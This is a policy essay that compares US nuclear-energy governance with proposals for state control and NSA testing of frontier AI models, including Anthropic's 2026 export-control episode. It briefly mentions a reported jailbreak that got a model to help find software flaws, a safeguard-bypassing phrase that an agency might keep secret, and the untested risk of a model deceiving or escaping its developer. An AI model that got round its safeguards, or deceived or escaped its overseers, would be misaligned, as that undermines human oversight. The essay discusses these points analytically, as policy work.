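In 1946 the United States made atomic energy a government monopoly, a stronger form of control than licensing, which leaves a technology in private hands. A civilian commission ran the monopoly and also built the country's nuclear weapons. Congress let private companies own reactors from 1954, and in 1974 it separated the officials who promoted nuclear power from those who judged its safety. These decades are a more useful guide to proposals for a government-run AI project than the Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, which supporters of such proposals usually cite. After the war, the government already had the technology and had to decide who would control it.

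### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

On 3 October 1945 President Harry Truman urged Congress to pass a bill sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. The bill would have given a new commission sole custody of atomic raw materials, plants, patents and technical information. The commission's powerful administrator and deputy would normally be civilians, but the president could appoint military officers if he declared a security threat, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, supported the bill.

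Many of the project's scientists opposed the bill. They had tolerated military control during the war but now wanted to exchange research freely. They particularly disliked the penalties for security violations, which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts at ten years in prison (the museum says five) and a $100,000 fine. The critics were partly right to describe the bill as military control, since it allowed but didn't require officers to run the commission.

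The four main Manhattan Project sites agreed to send scientists to meet senators three times a week, according to the American Physical Society, and Truman withdrew his support for the earlier bill by the end of November. On 20 December, Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that called for five full-time civilian commissioners. According to Atomic Archive, Groves objected to the bill's weak security provisions and the military's small role. The Senate then added a committee to represent the armed forces, and Truman signed the bill on 1 August 1946.

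### What the 1946 Act created

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), whose members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Act aimed to improve public welfare and promote world peace, but it made "common defense and security" the paramount objective. The AEC was therefore a civilian body with a national-security power, like the Commerce Department when it sent its letter to Anthropic.

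The armed forces kept formal influence over the AEC through the Military Liaison Committee. The AEC had to consult the committee on any matter the committee considered military. The committee could not veto an AEC decision, but it could appeal to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, and either could take the dispute to the president. The head of the AEC's division for military applications also had to be a military officer.

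The Act made the government the owner of all fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Existing owners had to give up title in return for compensation. The government also owned every production plant, except research facilities too small to make enough material for a bomb. The AEC could license industrial uses of atomic energy, but only after it had sent Congress a report on the use and 90 days of the session had passed.

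The law's most unusual part was its rule on information. The U.S. Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power, except data the AEC decided it could safely publish. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but restricted data was secret from its creation, a rule now known as "born secret". Read literally, the rule covered a physicist's idea for a better way to enrich uranium, even if the physicist had not seen a government document.

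### Civilians kept the secrets and built the bombs

The 1946 Act had harsher maximum penalties than the bill the scientists had defeated. A person who disclosed restricted data with intent to injure the United States could be sentenced to life imprisonment or death if the jury recommended it. These penalties are hard to reconcile with the National WWII Museum's conclusion that the scientists' campaign relaxed the restrictions on sharing knowledge.

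Civilians, not soldiers, started the secrecy around nuclear research. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had fled Europe, began asking colleagues to withhold papers on nuclear fission in February 1939, according to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. One paper that American scientists withheld showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists rejected graphite because of faulty measurements and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Civilian science administrators also introduced a rule that researchers should learn only what their own tasks required, partly to convince the armed forces that academics could keep secrets.

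The graphite case is good evidence that secrecy can work temporarily. But the Soviet Union, helped by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested its own bomb in August 1949, three years after Truman signed the Act. The domestic monopoly controlled American companies much better than it controlled rival states.

Civilian leadership affected who held the weapons, but it did not keep the stockpile small. The AEC kept almost the entire stockpile under Truman, whose administration feared that the military might use the bombs too early. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military gained custody of nearly all of them, although it still needed presidential authority to use one (President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). Declassified government figures show that the stockpile grew from about a dozen weapons in 1947 to more than 1,000 in 1953, all built under the AEC, which Congress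 had created to take atomic energy away from the Army.

### Private reactors under licence

Rivalry with the Soviet Union, which had helped lead the US government to restrict atomic technology in 1946, also helped lead it to admit private companies in 1954. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) find that American officials had no urgent need for nuclear electricity but feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would develop it first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on technical data and let companies own reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel, which it lent to the companies, and Congress did not allow private ownership of it until 1964.

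A company needed the AEC's permission to build a reactor and again to operate it. The AEC issued a construction permit if it had "reasonable assurance" that the company could build and run the reactor safely at the proposed site. When the reactor was complete, the AEC checked it against the safety requirements before issuing a licence to load fuel and operate. Designs varied so much that officials judged each application separately.

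A similar system for AI could require a permit before training and a licence before release, which would cover the internal testing that a release licence misses. But a regulator may find it hard to refuse the final licence after a company has spent billions of dollars.

Commercial nuclear power developed slowly. By 1962 six sizeable power reactors had begun operating, two of them without subsidies, but nuclear power still couldn't compete with coal and oil on price. The eight-year monopoly explains only part of the delay. Reactors were expensive, engineers still had basic questions about materials and cooling, and companies feared liability for an accident. In 1957 Congress offered $500 million of government cover per reactor on top of the $60 million that private insurers would provide.

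### The agency that promoted reactors also policed them

The 1954 Act left the AEC responsible for building weapons, encouraging nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. These jobs conflicted when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied in January 1956 to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers reported that there was too little information to be confident that the reactor would be safe there.

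In June the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional hearing that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although his agency had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The AEC refused to give Michigan's governor the advisers' report and offered it to its congressional oversight committee only in confidence. In August the commissioners voted three to one to approve a conditional permit. Congress responded the next year by requiring the AEC to publish its advisers' reports on applications and hold public hearings.

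The problem returned with larger reactors. In 1970 and 1971 researchers tested emergency cooling on a simulated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the break that had caused the leak. The test was too small and too different from a real plant to prove that reactors were unsafe, but it gave the AEC good reason to investigate. The AEC tried to keep the results from the public and from its oversight committee. It was seeking the president's support for a new reactor programme, and had earlier diverted money to that programme from safety research on existing designs.

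Walker and Wellock, historians at the agency that replaced the AEC, credit the AEC with careful rules and conservative safety assumptions, though they might be expected to judge it harshly. In 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity that the AEC allowed in liquids and less than 1% of what it allowed in gases. The AEC failed mainly in how it handled doubts about safety, because it had its own reasons for wanting plants to be found safe.

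Congress considered separate agencies as early as 1956. The oversight committee's staff advised against this, mainly because qualified people would be hard to recruit for purely regulatory work. People make the same argument about AI regulators today. The argument was stronger in 1956 than in 1974, when regulators could hire from a large nuclear industry.

After the oil crisis of 1973, President Richard Nixon asked for a new agency that could focus on licensing and presumably speed it up. In 1974, Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), giving licensing and safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and development to the Energy Research and Development Administration. The split gave the regulator a clearer mission but did not guarantee safety. In 1979, operators at Three Mile Island made a small mechanical fault much worse, and half of a reactor core melted.

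### Proposals for a government AI project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would start a project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up could not protect superintelligence from Chinese spies and should not decide how to use it. He thought developers and cloud companies might work for the government in a joint venture, or have a relationship with it like Lockheed Martin's with the Defense Department, and he did not expect it to seize them outright.

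In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The plan relied on long-term contracts with AI and cloud companies and gave their supplies the highest defence priority, but the companies would remain privately owned.

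Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued against such a project in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected that China would see it as an attempt to gain permanent dominance and would respond with sabotage. Aschenbrenner thinks China will race whatever America does, so the two sides disagree partly about whether American restraint would change China's behaviour. A government project could protect models better than a company can but still leave America less safe if it provoked an attack.

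The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written after the June 2026 order, argues that "soft nationalization" is already under way. On this view, the government first asks to see what developers are doing, then sets conditions on what they can release, and finally brings them into classified work while leaving them privately owned. The essay predicts a full takeover only after a crisis or if these measures fail. It also mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization". The term "soft nationalization" can be misleading, because reporting rules and safety tests are ordinary regulation in many industries. A company loses much more independence when officials decide which models it builds and who may use them.

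### What the AEC's history implies for these plans

A state AI project could still be secret and serve military ends with a civilian in charge. The law's rules on information would matter more than who ran the project. If Congress copied the rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a better training method would be secret until an official released it, and a university researcher who published one before then could be prosecuted. Congress could instead make information public by default and list the few kinds that officials may restrict.

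A government that builds models would also have to judge whether its own models are safe. The main bills in Congress would place a new regulator in the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. This conflict of interest is milder than the AEC's because Commerce doesn't build AI models. The conflict would grow if the government bought shares in developers, an idea that Trump raised in June 2026, according to The Cairo Review. The government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. If it owned 10% of an AI developer, blocking that developer's best model would reduce the value of its stake.

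A state project might also last longer than its supporters intend. The 1946 Act expected Congress to revise the law, yet Congress took another 18 years to allow private ownership of nuclear fuel. If Congress created an AI project for an emergency, it could make the project expire unless legislators voted to renew it. The safety regulator would need to be independent from the start, because the AEC's experience suggests that an agency that both promotes a technology and regulates its safety will keep both jobs for a long time.

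### Where the nuclear analogy fails

In 1946 the government already ran the atomic programme, so its monopoly displaced very little private business. AI, by contrast, is a commercial industry with millions of users. A government takeover would raise questions about compensation, liability, intellectual property and the constitution that, according to The Cairo Review, would be difficult to resolve quickly. The president might also need Congress's approval, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

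Researchers can also leave. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalised developer in China could lose its best staff and slow down, and this probably applies at least as strongly to America. A takeover might protect a company's existing models but weaken its ability to build new ones.

The physical differences are even larger. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a bomb. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, so stealing a kilogram leaves a gap in the accounts, whereas copying a model leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could send it in a little over two hours. Governments had already found software hard to contain when they tried to control encryption exports.

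Nuclear power stations and bombs are different machines, so the Atomic Energy Commission could license power stations while keeping bombs in government hands. An AI developer can restrict dangerous uses and give trusted customers more access, but it can't separate out a model's military capabilities, hand them to the government and sell the rest.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the nuclear comparison because his chips are also used for video games, logistics and medical imaging. He has a commercial interest in fewer export controls, but he is right that most uses of these chips are harmless. The Cairo Review adds that when AI executives compare their products to nuclear weapons, they strengthen the case for exceptional state power, which is related to what scholars call macrosecuritisation.

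### Do advanced chips restore the likeness?

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to fissile material. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them, and few companies can design or manufacture them. The chips sit in large data centres that use a lot of electricity, so inspectors could find and count most of them.

| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
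| **Can inspectors count it?** | Yes, by weight | Mostly, in large data centres | No, because copies can be anywhere |
| **Can a thief copy it cheaply?** | No | No | Yes |
| **Does progress reduce the amount needed?** | Somewhat | Yes, often quickly | Does not apply |

A government could follow the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 by licensing large training runs while leaving developers in private hands. A public size threshold could exempt small developers and universities. The government could also own some of the chips and lease them, as the AEC did with nuclear fuel. These measures would require far less intervention than nationalising a company.

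Control over chips would weaken as training became more efficient. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halved every year. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 10²³ after ten years, far below the thresholds in the state laws. Officials would have to keep lowering their threshold, which would bring more ordinary businesses under the licence, or accept that older dangerous abilities would become widely available.

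Counting chips also does little to contain a stolen model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a thief could rent them from an ordinary cloud company in another country.

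## Testing by the NSA: Executive Order 14409 and the bill to make it compulsory

The NSA has far less power over frontier AI than the Atomic Energy Commission had over the reactors and fuel it owned. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can let the NSA and other agencies test a model's hacking ability before outside companies receive the model, but they don't have to. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in November, would make the testing compulsory and could delay a release for 60 days.

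### How the order's process works

The text in the Federal Register assigns the work to the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA's director) and the Homeland Security Department (through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, which helps defend civilian government networks). The three departments had to create the classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not see the full results for its own model.

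The NSA's director then decides whether a model is covered. He must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The director of NIST, which houses CAISI, is among the officials consulted on the scheme's design, but the order does not list him for decisions on individual models. Developers can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. This partly makes up for the secret threshold, because a company can find out whether its model is covered, though not why.

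If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public release. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 July and to everyone on 1 August, the government's access would start on 1 June at the earliest. The banks would have a month to find and fix flaws in their own systems before criminals could use the model. The order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer the government only three days.

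Finally, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order separately directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These small organisations have few security staff and would benefit from a head start. However, joint selection gives officials influence over which companies receive a valuable product first.

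The order doesn't say what happens if the NSA concludes that a model is too dangerous to release. It sets no safety level and doesn't require the developer to fix anything. It states that the section on testing does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But that assurance applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic.

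### How the order shrank

American policy was stricter under President Joe Biden, whose Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used a defence-production law to make developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in the June order resemble those in Biden's, but it sees a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to protecting computers from attack.

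The June order also became weaker before Trump signed it. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government a 90-day window, three times the final limit. According to CBS News, Trump called off a first signing, saying he did not want the federal government to slow innovation.

A shorter window burdens developers less but limits what testers can find. Thirty days is probably enough to run an existing set of hacking tests, since testers can run many copies of a model at once. It may not be enough to invent new tests for an ability nobody expected, or to find the prompts and tools that make a model most dangerous. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss risks if the review is too short, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or major developers refuse to take part. The order also provides no new money, so agencies must pay for the work from their existing budgets.

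### The unpublished framework

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the White House would discuss the finished framework with industry the next day. The official who confirmed this gave no details of the framework's contents. Constantin found that the White House wouldn't say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it.

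On 10 September the text was still unpublished, and CBS News reported no indication of when it might be published. The White House had not announced that it would keep the text secret permanently. In November, MeriTalk was still describing the scheme from the wording of the June order and cited no published framework, which is weak evidence that the text remained confidential.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, has asked the White House to release the framework. Its strongest argument is that the public should know how the government interprets the law. The order specifies who decides and how long the government can have a model, but not whether testers receive the weights or only send the model questions, or whether the NSA can keep using the model after the 30 days. The NSA could publish both answers without helping a hacker.

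It is also hard to tell which companies take part, since a company's silence doesn't show whether, or how fully, it is cooperating. Sam Altman said in early September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process was "productive". He also spoke of working with the "safety institutes" in the United States and Britain, so his remarks don't establish whether the NSA, CAISI or both tested Astra.

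The scheme excludes at least one group of models. In August the White House told leading developers that it would not cover models with publicly available weights, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026). This has some logic, because the scheme is built around giving selected partners early access, and anyone can download an open model once it is released. But testing before release matters most for these models.

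### "Access to all the models"

On 27 August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an audience in Maryland that the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the NSA as having a key role in the voluntary testing programme. Kosiba did not name any companies. According to ExecutiveGov, he also did not say whether the programme was fully running or whether any developer had given the NSA an unreleased model.

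Kosiba was talking about buying AI as well as testing it. Access could mean using a model that its developer hosts, running a copy on a government system, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. In NSPM-11, a memorandum of 5 June, the president told defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff quickly, so the NSA is a customer of the companies whose models it tests.

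The agency was already using frontier models for its own work before the order. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*, citing an Axios report based on two sources, says the NSA was using Mythos Preview when Anthropic had limited access to the model to around 40 organisations. The NSA is also reorganising around new "mission centres", one of them for AI. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the changes were due to begin in October and finish in January 2027.

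Being a customer can help a tester, because analysts who use a model every day may notice abilities that a short test would miss. But a customer also wants the most capable product as soon as possible, and may not want the developer to remove an ability it finds useful.

### The bill to make testing compulsory

Josh Gottheimer is the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA. On the day Trump signed the order, Gottheimer called it a step in the right direction but said that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*). He announced the American AI Security Act on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

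Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, and the NSA would carry out the reviews. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The developer would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and release plans.

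| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| **Must developers take part?** | No | Yes, if a model is covered |
| **Threats examined** | Hacking | Hacking; chemical, biological and radiological weapons |
| **Length of review** | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | 30 days, with one possible extension of 30 days |
| **Effect of the NSA's findings** | None set out in the order | The developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations before release |
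| **If the government is late** | The developer can release the model | The developer can release the model |

A developer would generally have to follow what the bill calls the NSA's "recommendations" to release its model. This makes the bill close to a licensing system with a deadline, where the developer can go ahead if officials don't respond in time. American merger law has a similar waiting period. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and they can go ahead if officials do nothing. But officials who want to stop a merger generally have to persuade a judge, whereas the NSA's recommendations would bind the developer unless somebody overturned them.

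Unlike the licence in the MONITOR bill, the rule on late reviews protects developers from a slow agency. It could also allow a dangerous model to go on sale because the NSA had too few staff. Testers who hadn't finished by the deadline would have to choose between allowing the release and issuing broad recommendations based on incomplete evidence. An agency that expected to be blamed for a disaster would probably issue the recommendations.

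The bill needs a definition of "substantial modification" that is hard to manipulate. Developers change their models often, and even a small change can matter greatly if it removes a safeguard or connects the model to new tools. If the Commerce Department defined the phrase narrowly, developers could avoid reviews by releasing a new model as a series of small updates. A broad definition could overwhelm the NSA with reviews of routine changes.

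The bill has little time left in this Congress. If it has not become law when the new Congress begins in January 2027, it will expire, and Gottheimer and Lawler would have to introduce it again. Gottheimer said in November that Congress could deal with some of the national-security issues early. The bill's Republican co-sponsor and its focus on weapons could help it attract votes, but Trump might still veto it, since he rejected compulsory approval in his own order. Crowell & Moring sees openings for AI legislation where both parties agree, but concludes that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

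### Sixty days is a whole model generation

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and its successor, Opus 5.5, on 22 September. The 60 days between the releases equal the longest review the bill allows.

If the bill had been in force and Anthropic had submitted each model on the day it actually released it, reviews lasting the full 60 days would have made customers wait until 22 September for Opus 5 and 21 November for Opus 5.5. By each of those dates, Anthropic had its next model ready.

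The bill would not necessarily halve the number of releases, though, because the number of reviewers matters as much as the deadline. If the NSA could review several models at once, Anthropic could still release one every 60 days, but each would come out 60 days late. If the NSA reviewed one Anthropic model at a time and always took 60 days, the company could release about six a year. A developer with a new model every 30 days would then fall further behind with each one.

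The delay could also be shorter than 60 days, because developers already test their models before release and could submit a nearly finished model while their own tests continued. The NSA's review would then add little time unless later changes were large enough to require another review. The 90-day window in the earlier draft of the order would have been one and a half times the interval between the two Opus models.

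Whether a delay makes the public safer depends on how defenders use it. If banks and hospitals receive the model during the review, they can repair their systems. Otherwise they gain nothing from the NSA having it early, while foreign developers have 60 days to catch up. The order handles this better than the bill because one of the order's main purposes is to give selected partners early access. Compulsory testing followed by early access for defenders would combine the two and probably work better than either alone.

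As with a release licence, a developer could keep using the model internally during the review. If the bill delayed public releases without restricting internal use, developers would spend more time using powerful models that nobody outside the company had.

### What the NSA can do that a civilian tester can't

Gottheimer's point about security clearances is a good one. To judge how much a model would help an attacker, testers need to know what attackers can already do, and some of the best evidence about foreign governments is secret. For example, a civilian tester might be alarmed that a model can break into a certain kind of router, not knowing what an NSA analyst might know, that several foreign agencies have been doing so for years and the model therefore adds less to the danger. Conversely, a result that looks minor could supply the one step a hostile state was missing.

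The NSA also employs professional hackers and can compare a test with real targets. It knows how defenders of foreign government networks respond to an intrusion, so it could build more realistic tests than UK AISI's test of Mythos Preview, which used an undefended network.

The NSA's secure facilities are another advantage. Testers may need a version of the model without its safeguards, which would be very useful to a thief, and the NSA has long experience of storing material that foreign spies want. But the Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers. If five developers each gave the NSA their best model, one intruder might be able to steal all five.

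The case for NSA testing is much weaker for biology. The bill would have the NSA examine whether a model helps with chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but the agency specialises in communications and computers. It would have to borrow scientists from elsewhere in the government. That is possible, but it would remove much of the technical argument for having the NSA run the review.

The NSA could provide most of these advantages without being in charge. The Decoder, again citing Axios, reports that Britain's intelligence services have access to Mythos through the civilian UK AI Security Institute. In an American version, CAISI could run the tests while NSA staff supplied intelligence and designed the hacking exercises. CAISI would need more money and more staff with security clearances, and the NSA might hold back its best information. But a civilian official would make the final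 decision and could explain at least part of it in public.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The NSA protects American networks, which means getting software makers to fix flaws. It also spies on foreign networks, and an unfixed flaw gives it a way in. These two jobs often conflict, but a frontier model that can find flaws helps with both.

Under the order, the NSA's director decides whether a model is a dangerous hacking tool, but he also commands forces that want to use such models. General Joshua Rudd leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military command that carries out cyber operations. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, reports that he created a task force across both organisations to put commercial AI models on highly classified networks. A Cyber Command officer leads the task force, while most of the technical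 expertise comes from the NSA's AI Security Center. A former deputy commander told Politico that AI tools are becoming essential for both offensive and defensive operations.

Suppose an NSA tester asks a new model to examine a popular email program, and the model finds a flaw that nobody knew about. If the NSA tells the company that makes the program, everyone who uses it becomes safer, including the foreign officials whose email the NSA reads. If the agency doesn't tell the company, it can keep reading their email, but a criminal may find the same flaw and use it against a hospital.

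This has happened without AI. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before telling Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread through computers without the fix, disrupting hospitals across England. The NSA's failure to keep its own tool secret also weakens the argument that its facilities are the safest place for a dangerous model.

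The US government uses the vulnerabilities equities process to decide whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. Under a charter published in 2017, a board that includes civilian departments such as Commerce and the Treasury weighs the benefit of keeping a flaw against the harm of leaving it open. The NSA provides the board's secretariat. Order 14409 doesn't mention this process. It creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, which finds and confirms software flaws and coordinates fixes with companies. But the order doesn't require the NSA to send the clearinghouse the flaws that turn up when the agency tests models.

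Frontier models may reduce the conflict, because they will probably make secret flaws less valuable. If a model can find a flaw in June, the banks that receive the model in July can find it too, and so can criminals once the model is public. Keeping the flaw secret would then give the NSA only a few extra weeks of spying. But those weeks are more valuable to the agency when fewer outsiders have the model, which gives it a reason to prefer long reviews and short lists of partners. Under the order, the government helps choose the partners.

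The conflict could also arise over flaws in the AI model itself. The NSA might discover a phrase that makes a model ignore its safeguards. The developer would want to fix the flaw, but the NSA could use the phrase against a foreign ministry that had built a chatbot on the model. CAISI has no comparable reason to keep flaws secret, and it reported those it found in ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI.

None of this is evidence that the NSA has hidden anything it found while testing a frontier model, but outsiders couldn't tell either way because the scheme is secret. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring the NSA to report each flaw to the clearinghouse within a fixed number of days unless the board agreed to an exception. It could also have a civilian decide when a review ends.

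Somebody also has to fix the flaws that the models find. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA for the 2027 financial year, about $77 million more than in 2026, according to MeriTalk. The proposal includes at least $5 million for AI-assisted security testing at civilian agencies. That would help, but hospitals could still end up worse off if a public model finds flaws faster than they can fix them.

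### A narrow test and no clear appeal

The EU's code and the American state laws both address the risk that a model might deceive its developer or escape the developer's control, but neither the order nor the bill focuses on it. This risk overlaps with hacking, since an escaping model might break into other computers. However, a hacking test measures what a model can do when asked to attack, so it doesn't show whether the model would attack without being asked.

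The secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the NSA set its threshold too high, a dangerous model would escape review, and independent researchers would have no published figure to criticise. A developer whose model was wrongly designated as covered might struggle to show the error, because it might not see the tests.

The order gives companies no enforceable rights. This matters less while the scheme is voluntary, because a company that dislikes the NSA's decision can refuse to cooperate, though it may then risk export controls.

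Under Gottheimer's bill, a mistaken recommendation could keep a product off the market. A developer could probably sue under ordinary administrative law unless Congress decided otherwise, but the evidence would often be classified. The company's lawyers might need clearances to read it, and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. The bill could partly address these problems by requiring the NSA to give written reasons to cleared staff at the company and letting a panel of cleared judges hear the case.

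The panel would also have to work fast. If a developer releases a new model every 60 days, a court victory after six months would clear a model the developer had already replaced three times.

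## Export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US government has already forced frontier models off the market without a law like Gottheimer's. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two models that Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for every customer that evening. Commerce lifted the controls in two stages by the end of the month. Lawyers still doubt that it had the power to impose them.

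### Three weeks in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems.

Amazon researchers then reported a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that let Fable 5 help find software flaws. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

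| Date | Government action | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9 June** | No restriction | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| **12 June** | Licence required for any foreign person's access | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| **26 June** | Approved organisations exempted | Still off | Back for approved organisations |
| **30 June** | Controls lifted on both models | Back worldwide on 1 July | Wider access still under discussion |

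Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 even though it had fewer safeguards, which would make sense if officials cared most about who was using the models. The letter of 26 June named the approved organisations in an annex, so the government knew who would have Mythos 5. Fable 5 was open to anyone and depended on safeguards that officials no longer trusted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

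### How a rule about foreigners became a recall

The order did not mention American customers inside the United States, but to keep serving them, Anthropic would have had to know which users were American. An internet address shows roughly where a computer is, but not the user's citizenship. The order covered a French student in Boston because of her nationality and, read literally, an American tourist in Paris because of his location.

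If Anthropic had 100 million users, a nationality check that was 99% accurate would still have misclassified a million of them, and any mistake that gave a foreigner access could have broken the law. Anthropic might eventually have asked customers for passports, but it had no time to build such a system. It says the order took effect immediately, while Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

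The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, warned that a control on model weights could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The letter of 26 June exempted foreign staff at Anthropic and at the approved organisations, but only for Mythos 5.

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. It certainly made the disruption the order caused visible. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had little to gain from a long outage, so the threat of prosecution is enough to explain the shutdown.

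### What the two legal grounds allow

Lutnick's two legal grounds were section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, on emerging technologies, and section 744.22 of the export regulations, on military-intelligence uses. Commerce had never used section 4817 before, according to an export-control expert cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

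Section 4817 sets out a process for identifying emerging technologies, with consultation between agencies and public notice. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed it. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same abilities and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order withdrawn (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later testified that private letters need no formal sign-off from other departments, but this doesn't settle whether section 4817 required a public process.

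Commerce based the private letter on Section 744.22, which applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce has often sent similar "is informed" letters about computer chips. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that those letters dealt with particular customers and often came before a public rule. A typical letter might stop a manufacturer from selling to one Chinese firm, whereas Anthropic's covered all foreign nationals.

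Commerce could reply that a ban limited to Russia would be easy to avoid, because a Russian agency could use a front company in a friendly country or hire someone there. This is a reasonable practical argument for a wide order, but it doesn't show that section 744.22 authorises one. That section may explain the letter's speed and secrecy, and section 4817 might explain its worldwide reach, but neither section clearly provides for all three.

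### Why access may not be an export

Fable 5 users receive answers but not the model's weights, and they learn little about how it was built.

Commerce had long taken the position that this kind of remote use is not an export. Mayer Brown's lawyers, writing on Mondaq (2026), cite advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that businesses have relied on and that remain on Commerce's website. Under these opinions, letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export, provided the company doesn't hand over the underlying technology or source code. According to the Harvard Law Review, Commerce also said in a 2016 rule that "potential access" to a technology does not amount to releasing it.

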